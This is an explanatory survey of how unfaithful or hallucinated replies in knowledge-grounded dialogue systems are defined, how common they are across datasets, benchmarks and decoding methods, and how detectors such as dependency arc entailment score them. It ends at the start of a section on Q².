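# Detecting and repairing unfaithful responses in knowledge-grounded dialogue systems

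## What counts as an unfaithful response

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system holds a conversation using facts from a given source, such as a Wikipedia passage, a few retrieved documents, or part of a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between named things). Examples include assistants that answer from a company's help pages and chatbots that search the web before they reply. The language models in these systems write fluently, but some of their replies contain statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and the replies unfaithful. One remedy is to check each reply and rewrite the unfaithful ones before the user sees them. This check requires a definition of "unfaithful", and researchers don't agree on one.

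### The task

Two things go into the system at each turn: the dialogue history, meaning everything the speakers have said so far, and the source knowledge. One response comes out. Jang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*, write this as a probability:

$$p_\theta(\hat{u}\mid k,c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(\hat{u}_t\mid \hat{u}_{<t},k,c)$$

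Here $\hat{u}$ is the response, $k$ is the source knowledge and $c$ is the dialogue history. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), where $\hat{u}_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\hat{u}_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $n$ is the maximum length. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, the source and the history.

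Nothing in this formula makes $\hat{u}$ agree with $k$. The source affects the probabilities, but so does everything the model learned in training, and a false continuation can easily be the most likely. Faithfulness is a separate requirement. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) state explicitly that the response must be coherent with the history and "attributable" (their word for faithful) to at least one piece of the source knowledge. Under this definition, a reply with no facts in it fails the task, even though it contains nothing false.

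Suppose the source is this passage: "The Forth Bridge is a cantilever railway bridge across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, and it opened in 1890." The user has mentioned a trip to Edinburgh in May and now asks the system about the bridge. Here are five possible replies.

| Reply | Kind | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a cantilever railway bridge, and it opened in 1890." | Faithful | Yes | Yes |
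| "It's a suspension bridge that opened in 1890." | Intrinsic hallucination | No, the passage contradicts it | No |
| "Fowler and Baker also designed Tower Bridge in London." | Extrinsic hallucination | No, Tower Bridge isn't in the passage | No |
| "Oh, I'm not sure about that one." | Generic | It makes no claim about the bridge | No claim to check |
| "It's been a UNESCO World Heritage Site since 2015." | True but unsupported | No, UNESCO isn't in the passage | Yes |

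Intrinsic hallucinations misuse information in the source, and extrinsic ones add information that isn't in it. The UNESCO reply is strictly speaking extrinsic too, but it has its own row because much of the disagreement about definitions concerns replies like it.

### Faithful is not the same as true

The most convenient test of faithfulness comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement $s$ is faithful to a source $P$ if a hearer would agree that "According to P, s". If a passage gives only the Forth Bridge's opening year, 1890, a hearer would accept "According to the passage, the Forth Bridge opened in 1890" but not "According to the passage, the Forth Bridge is a World Heritage Site". Even small additions fail the test. A reply that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" fails if the source gives only the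 year.

Annotators applying the test were told to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy. If a misprint in the passage gave 1790 as the bridge's opening year, a reply with 1790 would pass and one with 1890 would fail.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set the two standards side by side. They treat an answer as a set of claims. Write $k \models s$ for "the source supports claim $s$" and $k \models \neg s$ for "the source contradicts claim $s$". A value of 1 marks a hallucination:

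$$y_{\text{faith}}=1 \ \text{ if, for some claim } s,\ k\not\models s$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1 \ \text{ if, for some claim } s,\ k\models\neg s \ \text{ or } s \text{ is a specific factual claim and is false}$$

A score of 1 marks an error. The suspension-bridge and Tower Bridge replies get a 1 for both faithfulness and factual correctness. The UNESCO reply is unfaithful but true, so it gets a 1 for faithfulness and a 0 for factual correctness. The reply that repeats 1790 from the misprinted passage is faithful but false, so it gets a 0 for faithfulness and a 1 for factual correctness.

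Valjakka and colleagues tested how far apart the standards are in practice, using 900 answers to quiz-style questions that a person had labeled for factual correctness. About 500 of the answers were correct. They used an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text supports another) to flag every answer that the dataset's short reference answer didn't support. It flagged 468 of the correct answers and missed 6 of the wrong ones. GPT-5.4, with a prompt that asked for something like faithfulness, flagged 381 correct answers and missed 4 wrong ones. With a prompt that separated "absent from the reference" from "contradicted by the reference", it flagged 76 correct answers and missed 47 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less between the two prompts, from 84 correct answers flagged to 54, so part of the gap comes from how a particular model interprets an ambiguous instruction.

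These reference answers are short, so almost any elaboration counts as unsupported, whereas a passage in a dialogue system usually contains more information. And the false alarms count as errors only if the goal is to detect falsehoods. Valjakka and colleagues don't argue against faithfulness as a standard, and they accept that it's often the right one where a system answers from evidence. That seems correct for grounded dialogue, if only because a checker with access to just the passage can't distinguish the UNESCO reply from the Tower Bridge reply. However, a system that rewrites everything unsupported will delete true and useful information along with the false.

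Some of the confusion arises because the word "hallucination" has changed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the input sentence. In summarisation, it covered any unsupported span, true or not. It now often means any fluent factual error. In the paper's example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

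Their remedy is for every evaluation to specify three things: the reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In grounded dialogue, the source is usually the reference world, the model sees all of it, and it overrides the model's memory. But Liu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated only if it contains a claim that is *false* in the reference world, and they mark claims that nobody can settle as "unknown". With the bridge passage as the reference world, the UNESCO and Tower Bridge replies would both be unknown, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the passage is complete. As unknowns, neither would count as a hallucination, though both fail the "according to" test. Work on grounded dialogue mostly uses the stricter standard, under which unsupported content is enough to make a response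 unfaithful.

### Intrinsic, extrinsic and the BEGIN categories

The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is clearest when the source is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Forth Bridge, opened in, 1890). In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) start from the entity under discussion and keep only the part of the graph within a fixed number of links from it. They define an extrinsic hallucination as a new span of text that matches no valid triple in this local graph. An intrinsic hallucination misuses a subject or object from the local graph, so that no direct path joins the two entities. A mostly correct reply still counts as hallucinated if it contains one such fault.

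Their extrinsic example is a claim that Jay Roach directed *Titanic*. Their intrinsic example is a claim that Roach produced *Meet the Parents*. This second example fits the definition a little loosely, because the local graph does link the two names and the reply only gets the relation wrong. They also had three annotators judge each of 1,500 replies from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Depending on the sampling method, 18% to 28% of replies contained only extrinsic hallucinations and 2% to 7% only intrinsic ones. So for that model and dataset, a detector would mostly need to find added material.

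With ordinary text as the source, the line is much harder to draw. BEGIN, the benchmark that Dziri and colleagues built from about 12,000 machine-written replies, was going to have separate labels for contradictions, for relevant but unsupported statements and for off-topic replies. In a pilot study the boundaries proved too difficult to define and annotate, so the final version has only these categories:

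- Fully attributable: the source supports all the information in the reply.
- Not attributable: the source can't verify at least some of the information, whether or not it's true in the real world.
- Generic: the reply would fit a large number of conversations and offers nothing new, like "Hello there!" or "I don't know about that".

One of their examples shows why the finer labels failed. The source includes the fact that Ringo Starr narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and, separately, the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The model replied that Starr created *Pokémon* and that it first aired on television in 1952. The source contains the names but not the date. The claim about Starr could defensibly be labeled either a misuse of the source or an invention.

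The generic category exists because acknowledgements and admissions of ignorance are normal in conversation, and Dziri and colleagues didn't want evaluation metrics to penalize them as much as misleading claims. Annotators labeled 23.5% of the benchmark's replies fully attributable, 70.1% not attributable and 6.4% generic. The replies came from models of the GPT-2 and T5 generation, so these shares are weak evidence about current systems.

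### Hard cases

A reply that calls the Forth Bridge the most beautiful bridge in Britain would be unsupported under BEGIN's instructions, which told annotators to count personal stories and opinions that way. Under the guidelines of Rashkin and colleagues, a reply that calls Louis XIV "a very good person" also fails, although the rest of the answer is correct. Actual labels are less consistent. The method in *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) puts opinions in a separate class from contradictions, claims that lack evidence and abstentions. For that paper, annotators relabelled 227 turns from four dialogue benchmarks, and the new labels differed from the old in 60 turns (26.4%). In 52 of the 60, the annotators found unverifiable material in a turn that the benchmark had passed, and in 18 of those 52 the material was subjective or uncertain. They worked claim by claim, which may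 have made them stricter, but it looks as though the benchmarks had passed a fair number of opinions.

Depending on the definition, a bland reply can be acceptable, out of scope, or in need of repair. Small talk such as "Have a lovely trip!" makes no claim to check, and BEGIN labels it generic. The full definition from Rashkin and colleagues applies only to sentences that an annotator could paraphrase as a standalone statement, so a question like "Have you heard that album?" can't qualify as attributable. They leave questions to future work, and in one of their two dialogue studies they excluded chit-chat by sampling only replies to turns that contained a question mark. Jang and colleagues are stricter. They target entity-level hallucination, meaning names that are wrong or absent from the source, and their illustration of it includes a reply whose only fault is being too general to mention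 the names it should.

Some questions can't be answered from the source. For example, the user asks what a train ticket across the bridge costs, but the passage has no prices. "I don't know" is presumably the best reply. It counts as generic under BEGIN and as an abstention under VISTA. Yet when Lewis and colleagues compared their method with existing benchmarks, they had to group abstentions with hallucinations, because those benchmarks treat essentially anything the document doesn't verify as an error.

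A system could also pass the "according to" test without answering the question, because the test ignores relevance. In one example, the user asks what era the British Invasion in music happened in, and the model replies with a list of bands. The annotators mark the reply as attributable because the list is in the document. A system could reply to every difficult question with an unrelated sentence from its source and still get a perfect faithfulness score, so higher faithfulness alone doesn't show that a repair method has made responses better.

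The definitions differ most clearly on statements that only an earlier turn supports. Rashkin and colleagues use the conversation history to interpret a reply, but never as evidence for it. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the annotator reads "he was 25 years old" as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released", then looks for support only in the document. Lewis and colleagues accept earlier claims as evidence. In one of their conversations, a speaker says early on that people called Elvis the king of rock and roll, then repeats it later, when the retrieved document is about Michael Jackson. Their method can verify the repeated statement because it stores the earlier claims, whereas the document alone provides no evidence for it.

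The looser rule suits real conversation better, since it would be odd to flag the system for recalling that the user is visiting Edinburgh in May. But it also lets a mistake that the checker missed in one turn serve as support in the next. The choice makes little difference in current benchmarks. Only eight of the relabelled turns moved from unverifiable to verified, and six of those needed the history only to establish what a phrase referred to. The choice would matter more in longer conversations.

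### Confident errors and expressed uncertainty

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that "hallucination" should mean a confident wrong answer, and that existing detectors respond more strongly to expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", than to such errors. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty apart, and 4 had done so in their own work.

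They also retested 14 detection and mitigation methods on two language models, using factual questions with no source text. For each question that a model got wrong, they tried many rephrasings. The model answered some questions correctly under at least one rephrasing. It got others wrong every time without any sign of doubt, and got the rest wrong every time but expressed uncertainty at least once. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave this last group the highest average hallucination score, 0.61, against 0.54 for the consistently confident errors and 0.43 for the errors that rephrasing could correct. When the rephrasings invited the model to admit ignorance, the detectors missed half of the errors that remained confident.

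The complaint about the definition is a good one, but this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Scores vary between detectors with a standard deviation of about 0.2 to 0.25, which is larger than the gaps between the groups, and the uncertain group held only 2% of the cases in the first comparison. Each label also describes a question across all its rephrasings, while a detector uses only the original wording. A question can therefore be labelled uncertain because one of many rephrasings drew an "I don't know", even though the reply to the original wording was a confident error that a detector should score highly.

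None of these experiments involved grounded dialogue, where a checker can compare the reply with a passage and doesn't need to rely on signs of doubt. But a similar pattern appears there. When Dziri and colleagues ran word-overlap and similarity metrics on BEGIN, the median scores were lower for generic replies than for unattributable ones. A system that rewrites replies scoring below a cut-off would therefore be more likely to rewrite "I'm not sure about that one" than a reply containing a made-up date.

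### Counting a detector's mistakes

Once there is an agreed definition, three numbers describe how well a detector applies it. Take an invented example with 1,000 responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Faithful | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of responses that are unfaithful before any repair (here 200 of 1,000, or 20%). Recall is the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags (160 of 200, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful (160 of 240, or 67%).

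A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of responses that are unfaithful. A detector that catches 80% of unfaithful responses and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones has a precision of 95% at a base rate of 70%, roughly that of BEGIN. At a base rate of 5%, the same detector's precision is 30%, so most of the responses it sends for rewriting were already faithful. The base rate also depends on how "unfaithful" is defined. Counting BEGIN's generic replies as unfaithful would raise its base rate from 70.1% to 76.5%.

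A complete system for detecting and repairing unfaithful responses has four steps: score the response against the source, locate the unfaithful words or claims, decide whether to intervene, and repair the text. Few systems have all four. Jang and colleagues score the whole response and rewrite it only if $\text{score}(k,\hat{u})<\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. They have no separate step for locating the fault. Dziri and colleagues' Neural Path Hunter doesn't score the whole response. A critic (a model trained to label words as faithful or hallucinated) marks suspect names, and a second module replaces them with names from the knowledge graph. In systems with a threshold, raising it sends more responses to repair, including some faithful ones that a rewrite can only leave unchanged or make worse.

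## How often responses are unfaithful, and why

The damage from unnecessary rewrites depends on how often responses are unfaithful, and published rates range from about 1% to over 80%. The highest rates come from small models that researchers trained, up to about 2022, on conversations that already contained many hallucinations.

### Training data

In those years, researchers usually built grounded dialogue systems by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model that already had general training and training it further on example conversations. Wizard of Wikipedia was a popular dataset for this. Crowdworkers wrote its conversations in pairs. One wanted to learn about a topic, and the other, the "wizard", replied with the help of a short extract from Wikipedia. CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are similar datasets with longer sources, about 215 and 300 words respectively, compared with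 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) checked whether the human replies in these datasets were faithful. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each dataset, using the BEGIN categories and two more: partial hallucination, for replies that mix supported and unsupported content, and uncooperative, for replies that the source supports but that don't fit the conversation.

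| Human-written replies (%) | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Faithful | Faithful but uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| TopicalChat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

Crowdworkers then judged 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4%, compared with the linguists' 62.0%. That gap is too big to be chance, so the measured rate varies by about 12 points depending on who judges the replies, even when they use the same definitions.

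In all three datasets, over half of these hallucinations were what the linguists called disclosure (opinions, feelings and personal experiences) rather than invented facts. People normally chat this way, and the crowdworkers had little reason not to. If the definition exempted opinions, the rate for Wizard of Wikipedia might fall from 62% to about 30%.

Dziri and colleagues then tested whether models copy the fault or make it worse. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the linguists judged 200 replies from each combination of model and dataset. The models were plain GPT-2; DoHA, which processes the document and the dialogue history separately; and CTRL, which adds control tokens to GPT-2 to steer it towards supported and less subjective replies.

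| Replies with any hallucination (%) | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 clearly amplified hallucination. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its replies were *fully* hallucinated, more than three times the human share. The paper's general conclusion is that models amplify hallucination, with CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia as the exception. But on the other two datasets, CTRL exceeds the human rate by only about a point or less, which is too small a difference to be meaningful in samples of 200. DoHA's excess over the human rate is convincing only on TopicalChat.

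CTRL's 36% also involved a trade-off. Another 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied large chunks of the source and ignored what the user had said. Only 19.5% were both faithful and cooperative, a smaller share than for the crowdworkers.

Dziri and colleagues offer several explanations for why a model might do worse than its training data, but test none of them. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to every example reply, including unfaithful ones. During training, the model also predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, but in use it predicts from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to more. They also suspect the way systems choose tokens and biases from the internet text used in pretraining.

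### FaithDial

One option is to fix bad data. In *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired ten crowdworkers to edit the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset. The workers first judged whether each wizard reply was faithful. If it wasn't, they replaced the unsupported content with supported content, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy from the source. They also added facts to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation.

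When the source didn't contain the answer, the wizard had to say so and then continue with what the source did contain. In one conversation, the user is scared of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs, and the source is a definition of surfing. The original wizard says it "absolutely" loves surfing. The edited wizard says it's a virtual bot and can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and then describes what a surfer does. The user's next message no longer followed from the wizard's reply, so the workers edited that message too.

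Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's across 5,649 conversations. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful. A large audit of the original Wizard of Wikipedia found only 20.9% of replies faithful.

The 94.4% of replies judged faithful presumably includes some sensible exceptions, such as the statement that the speaker is a bot, which a passage about surfing doesn't strictly support. In the other 5.6%, or about one reply in 18, trained people editing for faithfulness under daily quality checks still left, or appeared to leave, a hallucination. A measured base rate of 5% may therefore partly reflect disagreement between judges.

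Models trained on FaithDial were significantly more faithful than models trained on the original dataset, including on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which weren't in their training data. The pairs of original and edited replies were also good data for training a critic.

### Decoding

Training sets the probability of each possible next token, and a decoding method then picks one. *Neural Path Hunter* contains a direct comparison of such methods. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations based on a knowledge graph, and collected 300 replies with each of five methods:

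- Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step.
- Beam search keeps several partial replies going and returns the most probable one overall.
- Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens $V$ whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, that is, $\sum_{v\in V}p_\theta(v\mid \hat{u}_{<t},k,c)\ge p$. They tried $p=0.9$ and $p=0.5$.
- Top-k sampling draws at random from the $k$ most probable tokens, here 20.

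| Decoding method | Hallucinated (%) | Faithful (%) | Generic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 21.3 | 69.0 | 9.7 |
| Beam search | 25.7 | 68.0 | 6.3 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.9$ | 31.7 | 64.7 | 3.7 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.5$ | 33.0 | 59.9 | 7.0 |
| Top-k, $k=20$ | 40.3 | 55.0 | 4.7 |

The same trained model hallucinated nearly twice as often under top-k sampling as under greedy search. They think this is because the model often gives the correct continuation the highest probability, but random sampling selects a different one.

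They also report that more diverse (less generic) replies tend to contain more hallucinations. The two ends of the table fit that pattern, but the middle doesn't. Nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$, which draws from a wider set of tokens than with $p=0.5$, produced fewer generic replies but no more hallucinations. Some link is almost inevitable, though, because a reply with no facts in it can't get a fact wrong. A method that makes replies blander will therefore usually lower the hallucination rate.

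In OpenDialKG, 54.8% of the human replies mention names that neither the conversation nor the nearby part of the graph supports, so decoding can't be the only cause here either.

### Current models with a supplied source

Most systems in 2025 and 2026 instead use much larger models, with no fine-tuning on Wizard of Wikipedia. Developers prompt the model to answer from the passages and to say so when they don't contain the answer. The passages usually come from a search over a document collection, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

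The main benchmark for this in conversation is IBM's *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025). Annotators held 110 conversations with a live system about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government pages and technical documentation. They corrected the retrieved passages and the replies as they went, editing 92% of turns, for completeness and style as well as faithfulness. In each of the 842 test tasks, the model is given a conversation up to a user question and must answer that question.

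A language model judge scores each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, adjusted for whether the passages can answer the question. If they can't, "I don't know" gets 1 and any attempt at an answer gets 0. If they can, "I don't know" gets 0. The average therefore reflects both faithfulness and knowing when to answer, so subtracting it from one doesn't give the rate of unfaithful responses.

*MTRAG-UN*, the successor by Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), has 666 harder tasks, with more unanswerable questions and some too vague to answer without asking the user for details. The benchmark became a public competition, and *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, by the winning team of Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), reports scores for single models on the 507 test questions. The table gives faithfulness scores for models that received the correct passages.

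| Test | Human-written answers | Best single model | Llama, 70B version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTRAG | 0.86 | 0.69 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Command-R+) | 0.63 (Llama 3.1) |
| MTRAG-UN | 0.85 | 0.65 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.62 (Llama 3.3) |
| 2026 competition | Not reported | 0.90 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.86 (Llama 3.3) |

The last row is weak evidence of rapid progress, because the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, appears in both of the lower rows with scores 0.24 apart. The prompts and the mix of questions differed between those rows, and the judging may have too. Human-written answers, which annotators had checked for faithfulness, score only about 0.85, so a good part of the shortfall comes from the scoring method. When people rated answers to MTRAG's answerable questions, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both got 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 3.8 for the human-written answers.

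Comparisons within a test are more informative. On MTRAG, overall answer quality generally dropped sharply on unanswerable questions because models tended to answer anyway. The 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 did better on these questions, but only because they answered "I don't know" too often. On the later MTRAG-UN, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models frequently answered "I don't know". Vague questions remained a problem because models tended to pick one plausible meaning and answer that.

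Bondarenko and colleagues point out a flaw in how the competition tested unanswerable questions. All 97 came with no passages, so a system could get full marks on them by checking whether the passage field was empty. A real search nearly always returns something, and a nearly relevant passage is much more likely than an empty field to lead a system to answer when it shouldn't.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports the lowest rates. Given the correct context, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters hallucinated in 0.97% to 3.71% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on the device, did about as well, while the older Gemma 3n hallucinated roughly twice as often as Gemma 4. An automatic judge checked 2,989 answers for each rate.

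However, the same paper also gives a "calibrated" estimate, which raises the unfaithfulness rate of the most faithful Qwen configuration from 0.97% to 96.0%. The researchers attribute the increase to Qwen's long answers, which they compared with only a narrow set of passages.

### Later turns

Most of these tests evaluate one reply at a time. In a real conversation, the model's input also includes its own earlier replies, along with any mistakes in them.

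In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hallucinate when answering questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge with web access checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the rates were 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it.

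On the tasks with citations, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own errors, and found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation because the requests narrowed from "build X" to "fix this function", which gave the models fewer opportunities to invent things.

HalluHard doesn't supply a source, so it doesn't measure faithfulness as grounded dialogue defines it. One part of it is close, though. With web search on, only 6% to 7% of claims about research papers had a bad reference, but the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Finding the right document was the easier half of the job. (Many of these papers were PDFs that the models couldn't open, so a system with the full text in its prompt should do better.)

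Responses in later turns can also go wrong because the system retrieves the wrong passages. On MTRAG, the best search method found 89% of the relevant passages for first questions and 47% for later ones. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, separated the causes by giving models 750 questions that need several facts to answer, each in three forms: as written, as a list of clues in one message, and as one clue per turn. A clue might be that something "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire".

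Across 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% when the clues came one at a time, even though the search used everything the user had said so far. When the search used only the latest message, quality fell by 16.3%. If anything, these figures understate the drop, because the scoring took the best answer from anywhere in the conversation, and more turns gave the models more attempts.

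For some search methods, much of the loss came from the rewording alone, because the clues made worse search queries than the original question. In other cases, the search found the evidence but the model failed to combine it. Repeating the earlier clues in each message removed nearly all of the loss for some search methods. Handa and Azad measured whether answers were correct, but a system that accurately reports the wrong passage is still faithful. The rate of unfaithful responses therefore needn't rise by the same amount, though the result helps explain why later turns are harder.

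The number of turns in a conversation probably doesn't by itself make responses less faithful. HalluHard's programming results suggest this, and *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a deployed assistant whose accuracy in reporting database records fell as the tables got bigger, but not as the conversation got longer.

### Real conversations

Benchmark questions are deliberately hard, so rates from real use would be more useful. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 replies in 400 real two-turn conversations. The rate was 60.0% for math and number problems. The conversations date from April to August 2023, so the models are now very old. The definition of hallucination is also broad. When a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug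 instead, the annotators counted a hallucination because the reply didn't match the request.

OpenAI has newer figures from prompts that resemble real ChatGPT use. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made a major error in 5.8% of responses, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1, according to the news site AIgazine, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

Both of these test truth in general, and a model can do much better on faithfulness than on truth. The University of Hong Kong scored models from 2025 on the two separately, out of 100. OpenAI's o3 got 49 for avoiding factual hallucinations and 100 for staying faithful to the material it was given. GPT-5 with extended reasoning got 72 and 100. Error rates from general chat are therefore probably too pessimistic for a system that answers from a supplied source.

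### The range of base rates

Some of these rates count claims and others count responses, and the difference is large. Suppose each claim in a response has probability $q$ of being a hallucination, independently of the rest. A response with $m$ claims is then unfaithful with probability

$$r = 1-(1-q)^m$$

If 2% of claims are hallucinations and errors are independent, 18% of responses with ten claims contain at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is lower, but it is still higher than the rate per claim. OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses had a major error. Longer responses are more likely to contain an error even if the error rate per claim stays the same.

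A current model that gives short answers from the right passage is probably unfaithful in 1% to 4% of its responses. Long answers, poor retrieval, unanswerable questions or a strict definition of unfaithfulness could easily raise that to 20% or 30%, though this is a rough guess from the MTRAG scores, not a measured rate. Rates of 60% and above come from older models and datasets.

The following table applies the detector from the previous section's base-rate example to 1,000 responses at several of these rates. That detector catches 80% of unfaithful responses and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones.

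| Base rate | Example | Unfaithful responses flagged | Faithful responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | GPT-2 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 648 | 19 | 97% |
| 40% | GPT-2 with top-k sampling | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| 21% | GPT-2 with greedy search | 168 | 79 | 68% |
| 4% | Qwen in *MAM-AI*, worst prompt | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| 1% | Qwen in *MAM-AI*, best prompt | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A system that rewrites every response the detector flags would rarely rewrite a faithful one at the top of the table, but at the bottom it would rewrite about twelve faithful responses for every unfaithful one. The repair step would then have to be very good at leaving faithful text unchanged.

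## Scoring a whole response against its source

Those calculations use a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of unfaithful responses and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. Most published detectors do worse, and one that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another.

Whole-response scorers compare the response with the source, and some also use the dialogue history. They return a faithfulness score or just a label. The obvious method is to give an entailment model the whole source and the whole response, but this tends to fail in dialogue because one reply can mix two facts, an opinion and a question, and a single label can't fit all of them. Most scorers therefore break the comparison into smaller pieces or use something other than an entailment model.

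### DAE: checking grammatical links

Jang and colleagues decide which responses to rewrite with dependency arc entailment (DAE), which Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, developed for paraphrases and summaries. A dependency arc is a grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "suspension" and "bridge" in "a suspension bridge". The method has four steps:

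1. A parser finds the arcs in the response and drops those with little meaning, such as links to punctuation.
2. An encoder (a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers) processes the source and the response together. For each arc, DAE takes the numbers for the two linked words and for the type of link.
3. A small classifier converts these into a probability that the source supports the arc.
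4. DAE averages the probabilities over the set of arcs $A$:

$$\text{score}(k,\hat{u})=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}p(\text{supported}\mid a,k,\hat{u})$$

DAE doesn't distinguish contradicted arcs from unsupported ones, which suits the strict definition of faithfulness, where one unsupported arc makes a response unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett averaged the arc scores. They also tried using the lowest score, which would be the natural choice under this definition, but found it very unstable.

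Averaging the arc scores can hide an isolated error, especially in a long reply. If 11 of a reply's 12 arcs score 0.95 and one, attached to a wrong date, scores 0.05, the reply gets 0.875. With only four arcs, the same mistake would lower the score to 0.725. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) describes a later version that labels the whole text non-factual if any arc fails. This prevents a long reply from hiding an error, but a single wrongly rejected arc is then enough to label a faithful reply non-factual.

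People find it hard to judge individual arcs, so Goyal and Durrett generated the training labels automatically. They had a model write ten paraphrases of each sentence, then labeled arcs found in the original sentence or a reference paraphrase as supported. They labeled new arcs in the lowest-ranked paraphrases as unsupported, but left them unlabeled if they also appeared in the top-ranked paraphrase. On 100 sentence pairs, these labels matched manual ones 82% of the time. The best classifier matched 88.4% of the automatic labels on new examples, compared with 72.7% for labeling every arc as supported.

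With this training data alone, the classifier scored only 74.8% on a test of added content, the most common fault in grounded dialogue. Adding training examples with inserted hallucinations raised the score to 97.6%, though the test contained hallucinations inserted in the same way.

Conversation raises problems that paraphrases don't. A reply may end with a friendly question, like "Have you ever crossed it?", whose arcs the source can't support. Those arcs would presumably lower the score of a faithful reply.

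Jang and colleagues also use DAE as one of their main measures of whether the rewritten responses are better. An error that DAE can't detect will therefore go unnoticed in both the selection and the evaluation. They also report other measures, including the share of the expected names that appear in the response.

### Q²: asking the same question twice

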